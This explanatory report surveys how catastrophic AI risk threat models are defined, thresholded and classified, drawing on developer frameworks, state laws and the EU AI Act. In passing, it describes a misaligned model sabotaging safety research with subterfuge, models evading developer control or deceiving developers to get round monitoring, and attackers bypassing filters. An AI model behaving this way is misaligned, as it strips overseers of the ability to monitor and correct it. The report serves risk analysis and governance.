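# How threat models for catastrophic AI risk are defined, tested and revised

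## What is a threat model for catastrophic AI harm?

A threat model for catastrophic AI harm is an account of how an AI system could cause a disaster or help somebody else cause one. Whoever writes it has to name the source of the harm (a terrorist group, say, or the AI system itself), the capability the harm depends on, the outcome, and the steps that lead to it. Companies that build the most capable AI models use threat models to decide what to test for and which protections to put in place. Regulators and independent researchers use them to judge whether the companies have done enough.

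Most of the disasters that threat models for AI describe have never happened, and AI systems change within months, so the wording of a threat model matters a great deal. The vocabulary comes from computer security and safety engineering, two older fields that use the terms in slightly different ways.

### From computer security to AI

In computer security, threat modelling means studying a system's design, often with a diagram of how data move through it, to find where someone could attack it or where it could fail. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduce the work to four questions: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, what the team will do about that, and whether it did so well enough. For a small online service, the team might answer that it is building a customer database, that anyone can send the database commands without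 logging in, that it will require a login, and that it will test the fix by trying to get in without one. The practitioners value continuous refinement over a single finished document.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence side of a system. Security specialists differ over how far the assessment should go. According to *Tactical Threat* (2017), guidance from the software industry group SAFECode, some methods only identify threats, while others also rate how likely and how severe each one is, so that a team knows which defences to build first. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, but some people in the field use the word for the person who would carry out the action, a usage that caused problems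 when the term was applied to AI.

AI developers adapted the method to study the harm their models could cause. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents the view of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes how analysts map routes from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) to a severe outcome, such as many deaths or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask what a model could contribute to it. They can also start with a model's capabilities and project how misuse or accident might lead to harm. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches. Forecasts, expert workshops, historical comparisons and tabletop exercises, in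 which participants play out a crisis, then help to make a broad worry specific. For example, a worry about chemical weapons is narrowed to a model helping people of low or moderate skill with known chemical weapons, and analysts specify the tasks those people would need done, the model capabilities they would exploit and the other tools they would need.

A security engineer usually has a design to look at and a fairly clear idea of what the system is for. AI developers often write threat models for systems that do not exist yet, and a frontier model has no single use. The same biological knowledge, for example, serves both drug discovery and weapons work. Much of the route from model to disaster also lies outside any computer, in laboratories and institutions that the developer does not control. The analysis therefore relies heavily on expert judgement, whereas an aviation or nuclear engineer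 could often count past failures.

### Hazard, event, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which everyday speech blurs. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), written with the disputes over nuclear power in view, defines a hazard as a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the source will actually cause damage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in a large liner. The paper expresses this as risk = hazard / safeguards. The equation should not be used for calculation, but it shows that adding safeguards reduces risk without ever bringing it to zero.

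Their exact definition rests on three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, and the risk is the whole set of scenarios with their likelihoods and consequences attached:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ a measure of the damage. By their definition, the pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ) without the probabilities describe only a hazard. Even a detailed story about an AI disaster therefore describes only a hazard until someone estimates how likely it is.

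Kaplan and Garrick also reject the common formula that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both give one expected death, but few people would manage them the same way. They take more seriously the objection that any list of scenarios is incomplete. In response, they add an entry called "other" and estimate its probability, partly from the fact that nothing in it has occurred so far. That fact is real evidence about a reactor design with decades of operation, but much weaker evidence about an AI model released last month, so the model's "other" entry should get a correspondingly higher probability.

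An event lies between the hazard and the harm. In the weapons case that Chin (2025) describes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, the hazard is a model with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin admits that calling the capability the hazard is partly a choice, and defends it on the ground that such capabilities may or may not lead to harm. The ordered steps from hazard to harm form a pathway. Treating the event as a separate step helps distinguish measures that work before it, such as a filter on the model's answers, from those that work after it, such as hospitals and vaccines.

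### Threats without attackers

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as building scenarios that run causally from hazard to harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each. It treats threat modelling as the special case in which the pathway usually includes an adversary. Chin prefers the term "risk modelling" for the same reason, and points out that the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI chose it because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. This preference has some merit, because a misaligned system, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers or users intend, might do great damage without any attacker.

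Developers have mostly ignored this concern. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats", and the company's February *Risk Report* (2026) applies the term to sabotage by its own models, including sabotage through innocent mistakes. Both "threat model" and "risk model" are used loosely. For example, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post on Anthropic's August report, uses "risk model" in its title and "threat model" for the same thing in its text.

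Using the term broadly causes few problems as long as threat models are kept distinct from risk models. A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, with or without an attacker. A risk model combines a set of these causal scenarios with estimates of their likelihood and severity. This is close to the old distinction in security between listing threats and rating them, and most published AI threat models are closer to listing.

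Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, uses the terms differently in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. Shah's threat model combines a development model, which explains how people come to build a very powerful AI system, with a risk model, which explains how that system leads to existential catastrophe. This risk model is half of the threat model and doesn't need to include estimates, so it differs from the risk model of Touzet and colleagues.

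Shah shows why a threat model needs both a development model and a route to disaster. One old worry is that a system pursuing a fixed goal as hard as it can will seek power, survival and resources. This route to disaster is clear enough to suggest remedies, such as milder optimisation or learning the goal from human behaviour, but its likelihood can't be estimated without an account of how anyone would come to build such a system. The prediction that powerful AI will grow out of language models is a plausible development model, but it includes no route to disaster and suggests no remedies. Shah's own proposed threat model has both parts. Neural networks trained on many tasks acquire general skills; then the world changes, for instance because of a pandemic, and the system adapts competently but no longer does what people want. Researchers can at least argue about how probable this is and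 look for cases of bad generalisation during training.

Other writers on AI alignment have adopted the formula. *Threat Models*, a discussion-forum reference entry by Pfau, Multicore and Quinn, repeats it, and *Threat Model Literature Review* lists "lack of development model" as a weakness of an argument that power-seeking AI will permanently disempower humanity. Part of Shah's demand has been met now that very capable systems exist, but a threat model involving misalignment still has to explain how ordinary training would produce a system with dangerous goals.

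### The parts of a specification

Anthropic's February report describes each threat under a few headings: the threat itself, the role of AI, the potential magnitude, the likelihood, and the reason for giving it priority. Capabilities and safeguards follow separately. Taken apart a little further, a full specification has eight parts:

- the source of the harm, which may be a human actor or the system itself;
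- the capability that the harm requires;
- the access through which that capability comes into play;
- the steps of the pathway;
- the obstacles that already stand in the way, whatever the developer does;
- the safeguards, meaning measures such as filters, access limits, monitoring and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run);
- the outcome;
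- the baseline, meaning the tools or systems against which to measure what AI adds.

Two cases from Anthropic's report and policy show how differently the same parts can look.

| Part | Misuse by people: known chemical or biological weapons | Misaligned system: sabotage from inside an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Source or actor | Individuals or small groups with modest resources who intend mass murder | The AI model, through persistent dangerous goals, occasional ones, or mistakes |
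| Capability | Guidance that could raise a novice towards the level of an expert | Complex technical work with little help, and some capacity for subterfuge |
| Access | The developer's products, once somebody evades the filters, or stolen weights | Heavy use inside an AI company or a government, with power to alter critical code |
| Steps | The attackers get help from the model, obtain a weapon and release it | The model distorts safety research; nobody notices; developers train and release a dangerous successor |
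| Existing obstacles | Practical skill that written advice may not supply, and months of difficult work | The model's unreliability on long tasks, and people who check its work |
| Safeguards | Filters, vetting of users exempt from them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, security for weights | Internal monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals |
| Outcome | Mass casualties, in the worst case a pandemic | A large rise in the odds of a later global catastrophe |
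| Baseline | What the same people could do with the public internet | The odds of that catastrophe without the sabotage |

For misuse, the central quantity is uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what an actor could do without it. Anthropic reports a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had the internet, and another group also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25 per cent, while participants who used Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Every participant still ran into critical failures. The uplift figure measures help with two days of planning compared with having only the internet, and a different baseline would give a different figure. Anthropic finds it hard to translate such results into the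 real world because it does not know how skilled an attacker would be and experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters.

The sabotage case has no attacker to uplift. Its outcome is also unusual because it is a change in probability. Anthropic gives priority to versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, and such a rise could go unnoticed. The company divides the threat into eight pathways, from deliberately poor safety research to interference with decisions in major governments, and says the likelihood depends on how people use the models. Serious sabotage is very unlikely if models cannot reliably complete complex work and humans review their output. It becomes "highly plausible" if models routinely do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, especially when they have dangerous goals and nobody monitors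 them.

Unreliability on long tasks is an obstacle to sabotage rather than a safeguard, because it protects only by accident and developers are working hard to remove it. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk in both cases as very low but not negligible. Later that year it raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

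### From threat model to threshold, test and safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and responding to severe risks from its most capable models. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies first published these frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. The threat models METR finds most often in these frameworks concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

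Most of the frameworks connect a threat model to a decision through a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Google DeepMind explains the derivation most clearly, in a passage that METR quotes. Its staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then define the threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. The threshold serves as a proxy, because evaluators can test for an ability that a particular path requires, but nobody can test whether a model will cause a catastrophe. If evaluators show that the model lacks the ability, that path needs no extra protection for now. Otherwise, the developer must strengthen its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and says it helps developers avoid both adding protections years too early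 and improvising them too late. This approach depends on the threat model correctly identifying the ability each path requires.

OpenAI went through this sequence in public on 7 August 2026, for the threat of a cyberattack on well-defended systems. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this capability in an unreleased model called Astra after testing it for a few days and consulting experts. OpenAI did not claim that Astra had the capability, but being unable to rule it out was enough to trigger a response. The company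 restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, extended monitoring to every use of it as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. The measures applied to internal work because the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release.

The threat model is used again once safeguards are in place, to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI does this by estimating the likelihood of severe harm with threat models that take the safeguards into account. A capability test alone is not enough to make this judgment. Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace the model's output, which is expressed in terms of harm and likelihood.

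Two of Anthropic's models from 2026, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, show the difference between capability and risk. Mythos 5 scored far higher than an earlier model, Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as writing attacks on software. Fable 5 belongs to the same class as Mythos 5 but is meant for general use, and it has classifiers, programs that detect requests related to hacking and pass them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. An attacker with an ordinary Fable account therefore gets roughly the older model's help, although the stronger capability still exists. The risk rises again if the attacker gets past the classifiers, steals the weights or gains access to Mythos. The risk also depends on how many people want to attack and how well their targets have defended themselves, neither of which a hacking test measures.

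## How much harm counts as catastrophic?

Anyone writing a threat model has to decide how bad an outcome must be to include it. Legislators, companies and researchers have chosen very different thresholds. California and New York set theirs at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, one academic definition refers to several million deaths, and the European Union gives no number.

### What the definitions require

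California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property.

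New York has since adopted the same definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, banned the deployment of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or damage of $1 billion or more. The amendments of March 2026 dropped the ban and brought in California's wording, which appears almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's bill also had a higher threshold at first, with an earlier draft, summarised by a California State Assembly committee, requiring harm to more than 100 people.

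The EU's AI Act regulates "systemic risk" instead. Under *Article 3*, such a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the businesses and people who use the models. Amendments in 2026 left the rules for general-purpose models in place, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires the companies that sign it to assess the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation in every case, and to look for other systemic risks.

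OpenAI sets a much higher threshold than California. The April 2025 version of its framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These figures are at least forty times California's for victims and two hundred times California's for damage. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it leaves many lesser harms to its other safety measures.

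Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than adopting a statutory definition. The term covers the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the same phrase can mean very different things in two of its documents, and readers can infer little about the risk in one from a "very low" rating in the other. Anthropic is more specific about novel chemical and biological weapons, where it has in mind events with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. This still leaves some room for argument, since the pandemic killed millions of people and also closed schools and borders, and a weapon could match one of these effects without the others.

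Chin uses "catastrophic risk" only for harm on a very large scale, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, is a subset. Because severe disruption is enough to qualify, an event can be catastrophic even if few people die.

### Three invented events

Three invented events show where these definitions differ. The definitions apply to risks, so the question for each event is whether a foreseeable risk of it would count. The table also includes Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which starts from catastrophic outcomes but gives no figures for them. In cybersecurity, for example, it refers to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss".

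| Definition | Attack that kills 60 people | Cyberattack costing $5 billion, no deaths | Slow loss of political control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Yes, if the model behaved in one of the three listed ways | Yes, on the same condition, if property losses exceed $1 billion | No |
| EU systemic risk | Yes for a chemical or biological weapon; otherwise arguable | Probably | Arguably yes |
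| OpenAI, severe harm | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, plain meaning | No | No, unless it destabilises global systems | Yes, if it destabilises global systems |
| Chin | No | No, unless it severely disrupts the global order | Yes, if it severely disrupts the global order |
| Meta | Unclear | Probably | Probably not |

Suppose first that a small group releases a nerve agent in a railway station and kills 60 people, after a model gave it expert-level help with the chemistry. Both state laws cover this attack, but they would not cover a truck bomb that killed the same number with the same amount of help, because explosives are not on the list and humans carried out the attack. They also would not cover the nerve agent attack if it had killed 50 people and seriously injured nobody, because they require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The EU's code treats the risk of enabling a chemical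 attack as systemic whatever the expected death toll.

An attack that kills 60 people is not catastrophic by the definitions OpenAI, Anthropic and Chin use, but OpenAI could still have to act on the AI capability that helped the attackers. A model that gives novices meaningful help in making known chemical weapons crosses the company's "High" threshold, because the same help might lead to thousands of deaths in another attack. Companies use their definitions of catastrophic harm to decide which disasters to plan for, and the resulting safeguards can also prevent smaller ones.

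Suppose a cyberattack freezes the records of several hundred companies and costs them $5 billion. That is five times California's minimum, but the law also sets conditions on how the model acted and what kind of loss resulted. If criminals chose the targets and directed the model at each step, the model acted under human oversight, so the law doesn't cover the attack unless the model also evaded someone's control. Falls in the victims' share prices don't count either, so if they make up $4.2 billion of the total, the remaining $800 million is below the minimum. OpenAI's definition counts economic damage of every kind, but its threshold is "hundreds of billions" of dollars, at least 40 times this loss. The EU's code names large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks among its four risks, and Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, mentions economic security.

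In the third event, a government hands more and more decisions to AI systems over fifteen years, until elections no longer change what it does. Nobody dies, property is undamaged and keeps its value, and no single incident marks the loss. The state laws therefore exclude this event on every count, and OpenAI's definition excludes it because the definition covers only casualties and financial losses. OpenAI also requires that a harm it tracks be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, though a permanent loss of political control could meet that requirement.

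Chin lists gradual loss of control among six catastrophic risks, so a slow loss can qualify, although one confined to a single country might not disrupt the global order. Gradual loss of control fits the EU's definition best. That definition covers harm to society as a whole, the recital lists effects on democratic processes, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* mentions concentration of power. The code treats speed as a contributing but not essential characteristic of systemic risk. However, the "loss of control" that every signatory must assess concerns the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Citizens could lose control of their officials even if the officials kept that ability. A developer would have to identify this political risk for itself, and could miss it even after completing all four compulsory assessments.

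### Harms that no death count captures

The third event is difficult to assess because of its pace, and also because its harm is hard to measure. Deaths and dollars allow comparison between a chemical attack and a cyberattack, but there is no accepted unit for a lost election or a right that people can no longer exercise. The EU names the interests at stake and leaves the amount of harm to judgement. The code gives some criteria for that judgement. A risk weighs more heavily if it is hard to reverse, if it sets off other risks, or if a few actors can cause disproportionate harm. Two companies could still apply these criteria to the same model and disagree, and there is no numerical threshold to settle the disagreement.

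Meta's framework avoids having to decide how much harm counts as catastrophic for loss of control. It treats losing the ability to evaluate a system's safety before deployment, or to monitor it in operation, as a catastrophic outcome in itself. Meta reasons that nobody can list all the harms an uncontrolled system might do or foresee when they would occur, but that many of the paths to those harms involve the failure of the same few controls. An organisation can notice that its monitoring has failed long before anyone is hurt. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes, as Meta openly states, that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. Readers who doubt that assumption will consider the loss of these abilities a serious engineering failure rather than a catastrophe.

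Meta makes less room for other slow harms. It has four criteria for inclusion, which OpenAI drew on for its own. One is that the harm must be felt at once or be impossible to remedy. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may fail the criteria because they unfold gradually, and leaves them to other processes within the company. The definitions in these frameworks thus tend to exclude harms that accumulate, before anyone has estimated how likely they are.

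### How much the model must contribute

A disaster has many causes, so a definition also needs a clause specifying how much the model must have contributed. Suppose the group with the nerve agent had a 15 per cent chance of success with the model and would have had 10 per cent without it. The model raised the chance of success by half, which is a good case for saying that it "materially contributed", the test in SB 53. The original RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls a narrower standard in *California's SB 53*. In this example, the group was still far more likely to fail, so a developer could have argued that the deaths were never probable.

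Meta classes a model as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario once deployed, and as critical if it could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The nerve agent case might meet the first test but would fail the second, because the group had some chance of succeeding without help. The EU's definition of systemic risk depends instead on whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. If a model from two years earlier could have given the same help, a developer might argue that the risk is not systemic, regardless of how many people it threatens.

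Any such test needs a baseline. California's SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but only if the other source is not itself a foundation model. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Meta asks what people could do without general-purpose AI. Under all three baselines, a developer can't excuse its model by arguing that a rival's model would have given the same answer. SB 53's exclusion also covers only information, so a developer would find it hard to apply it to a model that helps a novice by correcting their mistakes over several weeks.

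Under the final RAISE Act, a developer can still argue after a disaster that another person, entity or factor was responsible. But several parties can materially contribute to the same harm, so blaming the attacker would not by itself show that the model's contribution was immaterial.

### Low bars and high bars

A low threshold has the advantage that analysts can study past events near it. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, and the NotPetya malware of 2017 caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Analysts can examine how the attackers obtained their materials, where they went wrong and how the damage spread, and then ask which of those steps a frontier model would make easier.

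Almost no recorded events are large enough to meet Chin's definition. If an event has a constant yearly probability p, the chance of n years passing without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. Eighty years without a terrorist attack that killed a million people are therefore compatible with a chance of almost 4 per cent a year, or about one such attack every 27 years. In addition, no attacker in those years had help from a capable AI system. The historical record is therefore of little use for correcting experts' estimates of the worst cases.

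Studying smaller events is not enough to understand larger ones. A nerve agent harms the people it reaches, whereas a pathogen can spread from one victim to the next, so records of chemical attacks contain little about how an outbreak becomes a pandemic. The best argument for a high threshold is that a team that spends its time on the attacks it can count may neglect the one that would kill millions. SB 53 puts 60 deaths and 6 million deaths in the same legal category, although it allows developers to set several tiers of threshold in their own frameworks.

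How high the threshold should be depends partly on what happens when a risk crosses it. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their frameworks, assess risks and report incidents, so including a moderately bad event adds fairly little work for a developer. OpenAI's framework can block a model's release or halt its development, so a threshold of 50 deaths would be much harder to defend there. The first version of New York's law tied a ban to a threshold of 100 victims, and the final version lowered the threshold and removed the ban.

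Reporting rules can set a still lower threshold, which eases the shortage of data. In California, developers must report any "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that injures one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the EU's AI Act, a single death can count as a "serious incident" if an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to it. Such reports would give analysts evidence about the early steps of a pathway to catastrophe, while the definition of catastrophe would still depend only on the last step.

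## What does a taxonomy of AI risks establish, and what does it leave unexplained?

After deciding how much harm counts as catastrophic, an organisation has to decide which kinds of harm to look for. Many organisations start from a taxonomy, which sorts risks into classes such as cyberattacks, accidents or misuse. Researchers have published dozens of these for AI. A taxonomy helps people check that they have not forgotten a risk, but they need an explanatory model to show which causes produce a harm and what would change if one of those causes were absent.

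### How the main classifications sort risks

The most comprehensive collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that its authors update twice a year. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built it. They searched for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, found 17,288 records, screened 7,945 and read 91 in full. Of these, 43 qualified, and expert recommendations later brought the total to 74. The team then copied out 1,725 risks, keeping the original wording as far as possible. Some entries are as broad as "Privacy risks", while others describe a single kind of data leak.

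The team sorted these entries in two ways. Their Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI causes a risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" class for mixed or unclear cases. To build this taxonomy, they tried an older scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on a sample of entries, changed the classes where entries did not fit, and repeated this until the classes were stable. They adapted their Domain Taxonomy in the same way from a classification of language-model risks. It has seven domains and 24 subdomains, which range from discrimination and privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

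The team could code 1,480 entries, or 86 per cent, by entity, intent and timing. Another 136 contained too little information, and 87 did not fit the team's definition of a risk. One source listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk. Some descriptions were too broad, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". The team coded slightly more entries, 1,506, by domain. The original authors attributed 42 per cent of the coded risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans. They placed 62 per cent after deployment and 13 per cent before it. These percentages reflect what people have written about and don't indicate which risks are likely. The Repository contains no estimates of likelihood or severity.

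*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) considers only catastrophes and sorts them into four categories by source. Malicious use covers people who deliberately do harm with AI, for instance by engineering a pathogen. In an AI race, competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems, although this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and the organisations that develop them. Rogue AIs are systems that people fail to control. The paper calls these causes intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, respectively.

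*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to society by accountability, using yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators. If no unified group is primarily accountable, the harm belongs under "diffusion of responsibility". If there is such a group but it expected no major effect on society, the harm is "bigger than expected". If the group expected a major effect but no substantial risk, the harm is "worse than expected". If it foresaw the risk but did not intend harm, the class is "willful indifference". Deliberate harm is classed as state weaponization if the creators act for a government and criminal weaponization if they don't. Every harm falls into one of these six classes because each question has only two possible answers.

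Chin gives each risk seven labels instead of a single class:

- intent: whether somebody means to cause the harm;
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful;
- entity: whether humans, AI systems or both bring the harm about;
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or several interact;
- linearity: whether causes follow one another in a simple chain or through feedback and cascades;
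- reach: whether the harm extends to outsiders;
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect.

Chin matches many of these labels with general countermeasures, pairing intentional harm with identity checks on customers, for example, and harm from several interacting agents with a map of their interactions.

### How frameworks choose their domains

Developers' safety frameworks cover far fewer risks than the Repository does, so developers need criteria for choosing among them. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention, as a "Tracked Category", if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

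- plausible: somebody can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm above the company's threshold;
- net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to remedy it.

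Three areas meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Others, including nuclear and radiological weapons, remain "Research Categories" while the company works on better threat models and tests.

The Frontier Model Forum looks for similar features in a risk but does not list measurability. It looks for risks that add to what existing tools make possible, have a credible pathway to extreme harm, and have severe, large-scale effects that could be instantaneous or irreversible. All its members' frameworks cover at least two of three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour.

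OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules, uses the four compulsory risks of the EU's code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Nuclear weapons therefore appear in a main category there, and self-improvement falls under loss of control. The framework includes manipulation, although *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had moved persuasion out of OpenAI's other framework. OpenAI has two classifications for the same models because the documents serve different purposes. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", so including a risk doesn't mean that the company can already assess it.

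The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's criteria cover only specific, named and measurable dangers. The objection is fair for the measurability criterion, since a danger can be severe even if nobody has found a good test for it. The Research Categories only partly address it, because they carry weaker obligations. On the last criterion, thezvi accepts that there is good reason to exclude harms that people can deal with after they begin. But persuasion by AI might be hard to stop, because the people it had persuaded would no longer want to stop it.

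Two of the five criteria involve claims about causes. To call a risk plausible, OpenAI needs a pathway to harm, and to call it net new, it has to judge what attackers could do without frontier AI. The company therefore has at least a rough causal account before it adds a domain. The threat model contains that account, but readers can't learn it from the category name "Cybersecurity" alone.

### Four tests of a taxonomy

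Coverage is the easiest quality to check. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks they collected covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains in their own taxonomy, and the broadest covered 20. Critch and Russell's scheme covers every harm by design, but they admit that full coverage alone is of little use, since sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also achieve it.

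Classes should also not overlap, especially if people will use them to count risks or divide responsibility for them. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), which presents a safety benchmark for Korean culture, criticises an earlier benchmark for separating economic harm from fraud, since both concern financial damage. Hendrycks and colleagues' categories also overlap. If criminals steal a model from a careless company and use it to attack a power grid, the case involves both organisational risk and malicious use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies risks by causal responsibility but acknowledges that many real risks combine several causes or are hard to categorise. In the Repository, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious use. Because its domains overlap in this way, its coders put each risk in the single most relevant one.

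A third test is whether different people would assign the same labels. The Repository has not yet passed it, because only one reviewer coded each risk and the team has not tested whether outsiders would agree. In a trial, two reviewers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 articles, but that is a different task from labelling risks. Any future test will have to allow for chance agreement. Two people who assigned the entity labels at random, in the Repository's proportions of 42, 38 and 21 per cent, would agree on about 36 per cent of entries (0.42² + 0.38² + 0.21²). If they assigned the timing labels in the same way, they would agree on about 46 per cent.

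Even one person can find it hard to apply labels consistently. Chin describes the competency of gradual loss of control as "variable" when discussing it, but as "competent" in the same paper's summary table. This may be a slip, but either label is defensible, since people could lose control to systems that work well or badly.

The last test is whether a taxonomy helps somebody make a decision. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) applies this test for an auditor, who has to know what outcome to measure, where to look for it and what to recommend. Most taxonomies list risks, the ways they appear and their causes together, so an auditor can't tell which is which. For example, worse outcomes for a protected group are a risk, accessibility barriers are one way that risk appears, and unrepresentative training data are a cause. A regulator who only wants to assign each risk to a department needs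 clear, stable classes but no account of causes.

### Why a label is not an explanation

Suppose that terrorists want a model's help with a biological weapon. They can get it by evading the developer's filters (F) or by stealing the model's weights (W), and in either case they also need laboratory skill (S). They succeed if:

(F or W) and S

Perfect filters make F impossible, but the terrorists can still succeed with stolen weights. Keeping them from acquiring laboratory skill stops them on both routes. This small model is explanatory because a reader can remove one cause and work out the result. If the AI model is already on the market, the Repository's scheme gives both attacks the same labels: human, intentional, after deployment, and the subdomain for weapons and cyberattacks. A reader couldn't tell from these labels that better filters would prevent only one of the attacks.

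A taxonomy can be called "causal" without showing where best to intervene. Slattery and colleagues describe their Causal Taxonomy as a descriptive framework for how existing taxonomies attribute risks, and they acknowledge that many risks arise from interactions between people and AI systems. They also observe that most of the taxonomies they collected are descriptive rather than explanatory. Even so, they suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to humans with training requirements, and those attributed to AI systems with technical standards. This doesn't follow from the labels, because the best intervention may not target the person or system that acted last. For example, a technical filter can stop a human attacker, and a well-trained engineer can prevent a failure by an AI system.

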